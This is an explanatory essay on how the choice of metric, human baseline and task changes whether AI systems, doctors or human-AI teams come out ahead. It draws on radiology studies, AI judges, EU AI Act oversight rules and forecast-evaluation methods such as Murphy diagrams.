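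The size of the AI's lead is less certain than the paper implies. All eight radiologists saw the same patients, so the AI's 69.3% accuracy in the first study is based on 75 answers. Its 95% confidence interval should run from about 58% to 79%, rather than the published 65% to 74%.

Replacing one radiologist with eight changed the winner in the first study. Chen and colleagues found that a majority vote of the assisted radiologists was right for 55 of the 75 patients, and the AI was right for 52. In the second study, the vote was right for 75 of 100 patients and the AI for 76. Together, the two studies don't show that the panel was better than the AI, and few hospitals could spare eight radiologists per scan.

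### Why advice can make a radiologist worse

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would treat or follow up. Seeing the clinical history improved their average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

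The average combines opposite effects. Radiologists did better with confident AI predictions and worse with uncertain ones. Scoring only the cases with confident predictions would therefore make the same assistance look helpful.

Agarwal and colleagues describe two mistakes with a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds, the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is not:

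$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{strength of AI evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only what the AI adds to their own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement ($b < d$). They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI's prediction is based mostly on the same shadow the radiologist saw, it may justify multiplying the odds by only 1.25, which gives 83%. A radiologist who double counts the shadow but gives the AI half weight would reach 89%, so the two mistakes partly cancel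 in this case. In the model, double counting can make advice harmful, but underweighting alone cannot.

The paper concludes that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. The team-error formula shows why choosing which cases to review can help. Suppose the AI with a 5% error rate is wrong on 1% of 800 easy cases and 21% of 200 hard ones. If the reviewer with $h$ = 60% and $f$ = 5% checks only the hard cases, the overall error rate falls to 3.3%, whereas checking all 1,000 cases would raise it to 6.75%.

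The answer key may favour doctors who have the clinical history. Five chest specialists saw that history and estimated the probability of each disease, and a disease counted as present if their average estimate exceeded 50%. Participants with the history therefore had the same information as the specialists, whereas the AI saw only the X-ray.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses the data using the specialists' average probability as the reference, instead of the original yes-or-no answer. If that average is 60%, a radiologist who says 60% is exactly right and one who says 95% is far off, but the second scores better against the yes-or-no answer. The choice of reference may therefore change whether researchers find that advice makes doctors overconfident.

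### Better than the doctor, or better than the AI?

Whether human-AI teams look successful depends heavily on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each difference in standard deviations so that studies that scored performance differently could be combined.

| Human-AI teams compared with | Average difference |
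|---|---|
| People working alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Teams beat unaided people but lost to the better of their two members. The change of baseline, not the metric, causes this reversal. The last two rows fit the team-error formula, since a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil when the AI is strong. The baseline may also be slightly too high because it is the better of two noisy averages. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved modern language models.

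Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4 gave physicians little benefit even compared with working without it. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The rubric credited written reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so scoring only the diagnosis might shrink GPT-4's lead. By contrast, on the patient-management cases in the o1 study, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

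Neither result gives a catch rate, because the physicians asked GPT-4 their own questions instead of checking a fixed answer. A physician who never asked about the right disease had no answer about it to accept or reject.

Recent studies of prostate MRI mostly compare doctors assisted by AI with unassisted doctors. In a 2025 study of 61 readers, AI assistance improved AUC, sensitivity and specificity, according to Consultant360. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance, although residents often changed their scores after seeing the AI's. These studies help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but they don't show whether a doctor's check improves on the software's own answers. The MASAI breast screening trial doesn't show this either, because it had no AI-only group.

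Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, examined how four doctors changed their minds about 730 lesions in 646 men. The doctors rarely abandoned a correct judgement to match a wrong AI output, and more often corrected a wrong judgement, which suggests they did not trust the AI blindly. The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, too often rejected correct advice.

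With brain tumours, reversing the roles worked best. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) tested 11 radiologists alone and with AI, and an AI model alone and with the radiologists' input:

| Who gave the final answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist with AI support | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI with radiologist support | 0.841 |

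The paper calls these scores balanced accuracy, but the radiologists' published sensitivity and specificity average 0.657 without support and 0.730 with it, so the label seems wrong. AI support raised both their sensitivity and specificity, so it helped them however one weighs missed cases against false alarms. The AI's gain from the radiologists' input was small, but it suggests that their input contained information the model lacked.

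### What falling disagreement can hide

In hospitals, the easiest thing to measure is how often doctors overrule the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through the rollout of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positives they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

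That fall could mean that they had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking carefully. In this hypothetical example, 150 of every 1,000 positive results are wrong:

| | Wrong positives rejected | Correct positives rejected | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 135 | 165 | 180 |
| Second year, better judgement | 115 | 5 | 40 |
| Second year, less careful checking | 30 | 90 | 210 |

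Both second-year reviewers reject 12% of positives, but one leaves five times as many errors as the other. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know which patients really had a clot.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined follow-up scans from cases where radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the software's advice. In 54% of the scans done within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment may have dissolved some clots in the meantime, and doctors choose which patients to scan again. The average also covers both radiologists who rejected half of the software's positive results and others who accepted nearly all of them.

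### AI systems as reviewers

Researchers also use AI systems as reviewers because human review is slow and expensive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models. The table compares GPT-5.2 with the referee the scientists rated best on each paper.

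| | Best human referee | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Significance of the correct ones, from 0 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 48.2% | 60.0% |

The human reviewer scores higher on correctness, but GPT-5.2 scores higher on significance and on the combined measure. Per 100 criticisms, GPT-5.2 makes about 12 more fully useful ones than the human and 6 more incorrect ones. It is therefore the better reviewer unless one incorrect criticism does more harm than two fully useful ones do good.

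The best human referees again come out ahead on volume, with about twice as many fully positive ratings in total as GPT-5.2. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while referees had no limit. An author who wants every serious problem found should prefer the referee's longer review, while an editor with little time might prefer the AI's.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI models could judge the criticisms in place of the scientists. Two scientists had independently rated 908 of them, and three models rated the same ones. On whether a criticism was correct, GPT-5.4's ratings matched the first scientist's 82.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 87.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.5%. The second scientist's ratings matched the first's 85.8% of the time, so the models look about as good as a human judge.

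A judge who approved every criticism would have done slightly better than any of them. The published agreement figures imply that each scientist rated about 89% of the criticisms as correct, so that judge would match the first scientist about 89% of the time without catching any errors.

The paper's error counts allow a rough calculation of GPT-5.4's catch rate. Both scientists accepted 743 criticisms, and both rejected about 36. GPT-5.4 caught 23 of the 36 (64%) and wrongly rejected 41 of the 743 (5.5%), rates close to those of the reviewer in the first example. Using it as a filter would raise the number of errors from 36 to 54. The paper's agreement percentages imply about 97 errors instead of 54, so the two sets of figures don't quite match, but filtering increases errors under both. By the lower count, filtering is worthwhile only if leaving in an incorrect criticism is at least 1.8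 times as bad as deleting a correct one.

### Why shared errors weaken a panel

Kim and colleagues measured agreement on whether a criticism was significant, using a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pair of judges | Agreement on significance |
|---|---|
| Two scientists | 0.44 |
| A scientist and an AI model | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Two AI models | 0.83 to 0.88 |

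The first two rows show that each AI model agreed with the scientists about as well as the scientists agreed with each other. But the models agreed with each other so often that a second and third model would add little to the first, so a panel of three models would not be similar to a panel of three scientists.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of errors and wrongly overrule 5% of correct answers, and the panel overrules the AI only when at least two of them want to. If they judge independently, the panel catches 65% of errors and overrules only 0.7% of correct answers. With an AI error rate of 5%, the results are:

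| How often all three make the same judgement for the same reason | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| Never (they judge independently) | 2.4% |
| Half of the time | 4.6% |
| Always | 6.75% |

Each reviewer is equally good in all three rows, so testing them individually would not show the difference. If they always judge alike, the panel is only as good as one reviewer and does more harm than good. The same concern applies to Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays both the doctors and the colleague who checks them.

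The AI models may agree so often because they share mistakes, or because they are all right and the scientists are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues say they have no direct evidence either way. In both cases, adding more models won't help.

Their criticisms of the papers overlapped in a similar way. Two AI models raised the same criticism in 20.9% of the possible pairings of their comments, compared with 3.4% for two human referees. Replacing one referee with an AI model would hardly reduce the variety of criticisms from a panel of three, because the AI covered 27.1% of another referee's points and a second human covered 25.8%. Replacing all three would leave authors with fewer than half of the points the human referees raised.

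### AI judges against clinicians

A small medical study shows shared errors more directly, because clinicians and AI models judged the same answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four AI models reply. A good reply admits that something is missing or asks about it. The same four models then judged the replies, and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written each one. One clinician rejected 24 of the 50 and the other rejected 15.

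| AI judge | Stricter clinician's rejections caught | Good replies wrongly rejected | Lenient clinician's rejections caught | Good replies wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 8% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 8% | 47% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 63% | 8% | 67% | 20% |
| Reject unless all four approve | 67% | 12% | 67% | 26% |

All four judges approved eight of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, compared with about two expected if they had made their mistakes independently. In total, the judges unanimously approved 31 replies. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of these and the lenient clinician accepted 84%, so part of the judges' disagreement with the stricter clinician reflects a difference in standards.

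Requiring all four judges to approve a reply caught barely more bad replies than using Grok alone. The sample is too small to rank the judges reliably, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, but all four judges were clearly more lenient than the clinician.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, the second-lowest rate among the models. When the other three models judged those replies, the figure was 30% and GPT-5.5 ranked third. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains part of the difference. The remaining gap of about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

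*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with 149 physicians. The physicians chose between four AI systems' answers to 620 real clinical questions and rated OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, best. The AI judges generally picked the same winner but disagreed with the physicians about the order of the rest. Correlation with the physicians' rankings, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.200 for GPT-5.5 and −0.067 for a jury of AI models.

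The AI judges look adequate for choosing the best system but poor at ranking the rest. The correlations somewhat exaggerate how poor, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbours changes a correlation by 0.33, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy. Still, the jury did worse than two of the individual judges, so adding more judges did not solve the problem. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey, which is a reason for caution about its win but matters less for the comparison of judges.

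### What European law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk AI system must make possible. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

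- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule its output
- interrupt it safely

The article requires "effective" oversight but doesn't say how to measure it. It sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on wrongful overrides and no test of whether the AI makes fewer errors with human review than without it. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but these describe the AI alone. The eight radiologists in the prostate study could overrule the AI and had seen both its scores and their own, but their review made its results worse.

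The article also warns about automation bias, the habit of relying too much on an AI's output, but not about the opposite habit of rejecting good advice, which Agarwal and Chen and their colleagues found. Training reviewers to be more sceptical could raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, so whether it helped would depend on how often the AI was wrong.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watch list. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, adding the second check cuts the share of false matches that get through from 40% to 16%, but raises the share of true matches rejected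 from 5% to almost 10%. The share of false matches that get through stays close to 40% if the same lookalikes fool both people.

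## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to test a verdict

In the nine cases, the apparent winner or the size of its lead changed for three reasons. Some researchers scored the same answers with different weights on each kind of error. Others compared AI with different people, or summarised the same people's results differently. Still others changed the task, or the outcome that counted as success. Only a change of weights can cause a reversal in the strict sense, because it leaves both sides' answers and the human baseline unchanged. The table sorts each case by its most important change.

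| Main change | Case | What happened | Strict reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on errors | Image classifiers | Radiologists led by AUC, the network by share of labels right | Documented |
| Weights on errors | Prediction markets | PaLM 2 led on the Brier score, the market on a reweighted version | Documented |
| Weights on errors | Language benchmarks | Systems passed people on exact match before they did on F1 | Documented |
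| Weights on errors | Diagnosis | Models led on accuracy, but missed emergencies remain unscored | Possible |
| Human baseline | Breast screening | The best systems beat one reader but not the consensus of two | Possible, in the DREAM data |
| Human baseline | ForecastBench | AI drew roughly level with the superforecasters' median and may be ahead of a typical individual | Only against the general public |
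| Human baseline | Metaculus | Bots won an open tournament, but a professional team stayed narrowly ahead | None found |
| Human baseline | Human reviewers | Human-AI teams beat people alone but not the better of person and AI | Documented, for reviews of scientific papers |
| Task or outcome | AI agents | AI led on office tasks, professionals on freelance projects | None found |

Several of the documented reversals are weak examples. The market's win over PaLM 2 relied on an improper score, the network's lead on chest X-rays depends on a human figure that looks too low, and the metrics disagreed on SQuAD for only a few months. The reviews of scientific papers are a better example, because the best human referee made fewer incorrect criticisms while the AI made more criticisms that were fully useful.

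In other comparisons, the same side won under every metric researchers tried. The AI beat eight radiologists at reading prostate scans on all four metrics. The budget version of MAI-DxO beat physicians on both accuracy and cost. Human programmers beat AI agents on both automated tests and maintainers' judgements.

Changing the baseline or the task often affected the result more than changing the metric did. AI was well ahead of professionals on GDPval but far behind them on the Remote Labor Index, and MAI-DxO's lead shrank by 19 percentage points when the physicians could use reference materials. In most of the strict reversals, by contrast, the lead was narrow on at least one of the two metrics.

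### Yes-or-no answers: compare the errors

For yes-or-no answers, sensitivity and specificity are enough to tell whether weighting false positives and false negatives differently could change the winner. If one side is better on one of these measures and no worse on the other, it has the lower loss at every weighting and every base rate. This is called dominance, and the dominant side also scores higher on accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and net benefit. The AI in the prostate study dominated the average radiologist.

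If each side is better on one measure, the winner changes at the ratio of extra false alarms to extra positives caught, which was 4.5 for the human and model with 1,000 cases. That ratio depends on the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

| Share of cases that are positive | The human is better if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 false alarms |
| 10% | 4.5 false alarms |
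| 1% | 49.5 false alarms |

A doctor who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should therefore choose the human when 10% of patients have the disease and the model when 1% do. A verdict is reliable only if everyone who might use the answers falls on the same side of the break-even ratio.

With three or more competitors, comparing them in pairs can mislead. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that a competitor can be useless at every cost ratio even though no single rival dominates it. Suppose three readers have these results:

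| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 60% | 5% |
| Reader B | 72% | 20% |
| Reader C | 90% | 30% |

Reader B catches more cases than A and raises fewer false alarms than C. But a clinic that randomly sent 40% of its patients to A and 60% to C would have B's false-alarm rate and a sensitivity of 78%, six points above B's. That mix lies on the straight line from A to C on the ROC plot. So however the clinic weighs missed cases against false alarms, A or C has a lower loss than B.

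For a system with an adjustable threshold, the test compares the person's point with the system's whole ROC curve. If the curve passes above and to the left of the point, the system dominates the person at some threshold. If the point is above the curve, the person usually has the lower loss at some cost ratios. The exception is a point inside a dent in the curve, below a straight line between two of the system's points. As with Reader B, at every cost ratio some threshold then gives the system a lower loss than the person.

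All of these tests give every miss equal weight. If an AI misses eight slow-growing cancers and a doctor misses seven aggressive ones, the doctor has fewer misses but may do more harm. Researchers can deal with this by counting severe and mild cases separately.

### Probabilities: the Murphy diagram

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a similar test for probability forecasts. Its Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average loss at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. As before, the loss is $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. Since every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these losses, a forecaster whose curve is never above the other's does at least as well under all of them. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better depends on the proper rule chosen.

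Suppose a person and two models forecast four events.

| Event | Happened? | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | No | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The next table gives their total losses at five thresholds, one from each range in which the losses differ. At a threshold of 35%, for example, the person's only mistake is a false alarm on event 3, which adds 0.35 to the person's total loss.

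| Threshold | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A's loss is no higher than the person's at any threshold, so no proper scoring rule can favour the person, even though the person had the better forecast for event 1. Model B beats the person on the Brier score (0.098 against 0.125) and the log score (0.31 against 0.43). But the person has the lower loss at thresholds between 40% and 60%, and gets all four events right at a cut-off of 50%, while Model B gets three right. So a forecaster that does better on both the Brier and log scores isn't necessarily better for everyone.

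Ehm and colleagues show that checking the losses at each stated probability and just below it is enough to cover every possible threshold. No decision changes between two neighbouring stated probabilities, so each forecaster's loss is a straight line there.

Dominance seems to be uncommon. Ehm and colleagues tried the method on artificial data imitating ten members of the public who forecast 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. Neither side can have dominated in the thunderstorm forecasts that Loveday and colleagues studied, because the meteorologists won on the Brier score and the automated system won on the score for two thresholds.

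Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that if two forecasters are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves. Without calibration, a model can have the higher ROC curve and still lead to worse decisions. Improper metrics can also favour a dominated forecaster. For instance, someone who always states the base rate can have a lower calibration error than a far more useful forecaster.

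### How much data the test needs

A lower curve on the questions tested might not stay lower on new ones. Ehm and colleagues compared professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession with those of a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower loss at every threshold, but the 95% confidence bands ruled out a tie only at low thresholds. The professionals also had current-quarter information that the model lacked.

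Often, only a few of the questions affect the comparison at a given threshold, because two forecasters' losses differ only where one forecast is above the threshold and the other is below. Suppose an AI and a person answer 100 questions but are on opposite sides of a 90% threshold on only five, where the AI says 95% and the person says 85%. If such events happen 94% of the time, the AI has the lower expected loss at that threshold. But if just one of the five events fails to happen, the AI's total loss on those questions will be 0.9 and the person's 0.4. The chance of at least one failure is about 27%, so the two loss curves could easily cross there by luck.

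Ehm and colleagues' confidence bands apply to one threshold at a time, so someone who looks for a crossing anywhere in the diagram has many chances to find a false one. Ehm and Krüger (2017) propose a test for the whole curve in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*. They calculate the difference between the two forecasters' losses on each question, then repeatedly flip the signs of those differences at random to see how large a gap chance can produce. If the real gap against a forecaster is larger than almost all the random ones, they reject the hypothesis that this forecaster dominates.

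Passing that test doesn't prove that a forecaster is dominant. Two equally good forecasters would usually both pass, and many unequal pairs would too if there were few questions. The one-sided test also relied on a mathematical inequality that Ehm and Krüger had not proved.

Limiting the comparison to thresholds that real users might hold makes a clear result more likely. It also avoids rejecting a good forecaster because of a crossing at 99% that affects nobody.

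### Guidance on metrics

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply two criteria to 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of their guidance for medical AI. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

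A short calculation shows what is wrong with F1. It can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{cases flagged} + \text{cases positive}}.$$

Flagging one more case that has a probability $p$ of being positive adds an expected $2p$ to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than $F_1/2$. To raise its score, a system with an F1 of 0.8 should flag cases with a probability above 40%, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A system with an F1 of 0.4 should flag cases above 20%, which treats a miss as four times as bad. The relative weight of the two errors should depend on what happens to the patients, but under F1 it depends on how well the system performs.

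F1 also depends on which outcome researchers label as positive. Suppose the human and model from the first example judge cases of which 25% are diseased. The human wins by 0.72 to 0.69 if "diseased" is the positive label, but the same answers put the model ahead by 0.91 to 0.87 if "healthy" is.

Some other guidance still recommends F1. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedics, calls F1 and a related measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, particularly important when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Van Calster and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the consequences of an error depend on the decision being made, not on how rare the outcome is among patients. Their argument is better, though they make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where there may be no clear way to count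 true negatives. STORM-AI also recommends that researchers justify their metrics by the clinical consequences of different errors, and anyone who did this carefully would seldom choose F1.

Van Calster and colleagues consider it essential to report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. Dimitriadis and colleagues would replace the AUC with a measure of how much the recalibrated predictions improve the Brier score compared with always predicting the base rate.

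This list is hard to apply when comparing AI with doctors, because three of the four items require a probability or score for every patient. A doctor who only says yes or no can be compared on net benefit, but has no calibration plot. Researchers who want a full comparison should ask the doctors for probabilities. Otherwise, they should publish both sides' sensitivity and specificity, which Van Calster and colleagues treat as optional.

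### Guidance on human baselines

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report when they test a model for dangerous chemical or biological abilities. If there is a human baseline, the report should at least give:

- the number of participants and their qualifications
- summary statistics for their performance
- how much time they had
- what resources they could use, such as the internet

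For full credit, it should also describe how the researchers recruited and motivated the participants, how long a typical question took them, how uncertain the human score is, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) lets evaluators choose the summary statistic but asks them to justify the choice, which can change whether AI or humans come out ahead. In its invented examples, an AI model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run, while human experts average 62%. If those figures came from the same test, the experts would beat the model's average but lose to its best run. For a dangerous ability, the best run may matter more because one success could be enough to cause harm. A judgment of skill should compare the model's average with the experts' average. STREAM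 also says that human and AI results should use the same metrics wherever possible.

According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues documents several problems with baselines: small or convenience samples, different tests for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. STREAM cites the position paper for its advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy, researchers need about 900 independent answers from each side, or fewer if both sides answer the same questions.

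Published tests fall far short of this guidance. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 tests of models that work with images and text. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Some comparisons use a human score that nobody measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human level at 100% for two benchmarks, one of office work and one of household robotics, because people routinely do such tasks. But in METR's study of code, maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so 100% may be too high a standard.

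Experts disagree about which people to test:

| Source | Recommended or chosen baseline |
|---|---|
| STREAM | Usually experts in the field |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| *From Human-Level AI Tales* | The whole distribution of human performance |
| *TasteVal* (2026) | The best expert attempt at each task |

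These differences mostly reflect different purposes. Experts are the natural comparison for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a broad sample is better for measuring how close AI is to general human ability. The same model can do well against one group and badly against the other. In 2024, the best model on ForecastBench was level with the public and well behind the superforecasters.

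TasteVal's baseline is the most demanding. At least two experts attempt each research task, with the same time and computing budgets as the AI, and only the best expert attempt counts. If the AI and two experts were equally skilled, the AI would come first on only a third of the tasks. With four experts, it would come first on a fifth. So an AI can win less than half the time against this baseline and still match or beat the typical expert.

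*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends testing people and AI under the same conditions, including instructions, answer format and tools. STREAM allows a different format if the report mentions it, because a test built for models may be awkward for people to use. That seems better for format, but time and tools need more care because they can change how well people do, not just how comfortable they are.

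The two sets of guidance also conflict on reporting uncertainty. STREAM calls for a confidence interval or similar measure for all performance statistics, but Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for clinical utility, where they say the need for one is debated. A hospital that must choose between two options can reasonably pick the one with the higher expected benefit even if the difference is uncertain, but a claim that AI is better than doctors needs the interval.

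### The case for one headline metric

Researchers who choose a metric after seeing the results can often find one that favours the side they prefer. Suppose an AI and a group of people are equally good, and the researchers can choose from five metrics and three human baselines. If the 15 comparisons were independent, the AI would have a 32% chance of a statistically significant win in at least one. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the 2.5% for a single comparison.

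Naming the metric in advance prevents this and tells participants what to aim for. A doctor who knows that only accuracy counts may leave a rare but deadly disease off a short list. The economist Andrew Patton, whom Ehm and colleagues quote with approval, argued in 2015 that people who commission forecasts should specify the exact loss function they will use. Competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle already do this. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance to prevent "performance hacking".

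Flores and colleagues suggest choosing the metric by asking two questions about the decision:

| | Each case decided on its own | Limited places, such as intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit | Share of the selected cases that are positive |
| Threshold or number of places uncertain | Brier or log score | AUC |

Their survey of 2024 conference papers suggests that researchers seldom choose metrics this way. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score, although uncertain thresholds and separate decisions are common in practice.

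The main objection to a single metric is that it can't suit everyone. Ehm and colleagues give the example of national weather services, whose forecasts serve many groups with different costs, some of them unknown or confidential. A headline metric for these forecasts would favour some users over others, even if it were chosen in advance.

Researchers can answer most of that objection by publishing the full error counts or Murphy curves alongside the headline result. Readers who weigh the errors differently can then work out which side wins for them, while the researchers are still held to the metric they announced. Researchers should also fix the human baseline and the test cases when they announce the metric, because choosing them later gives the same freedom to find a favourable result.
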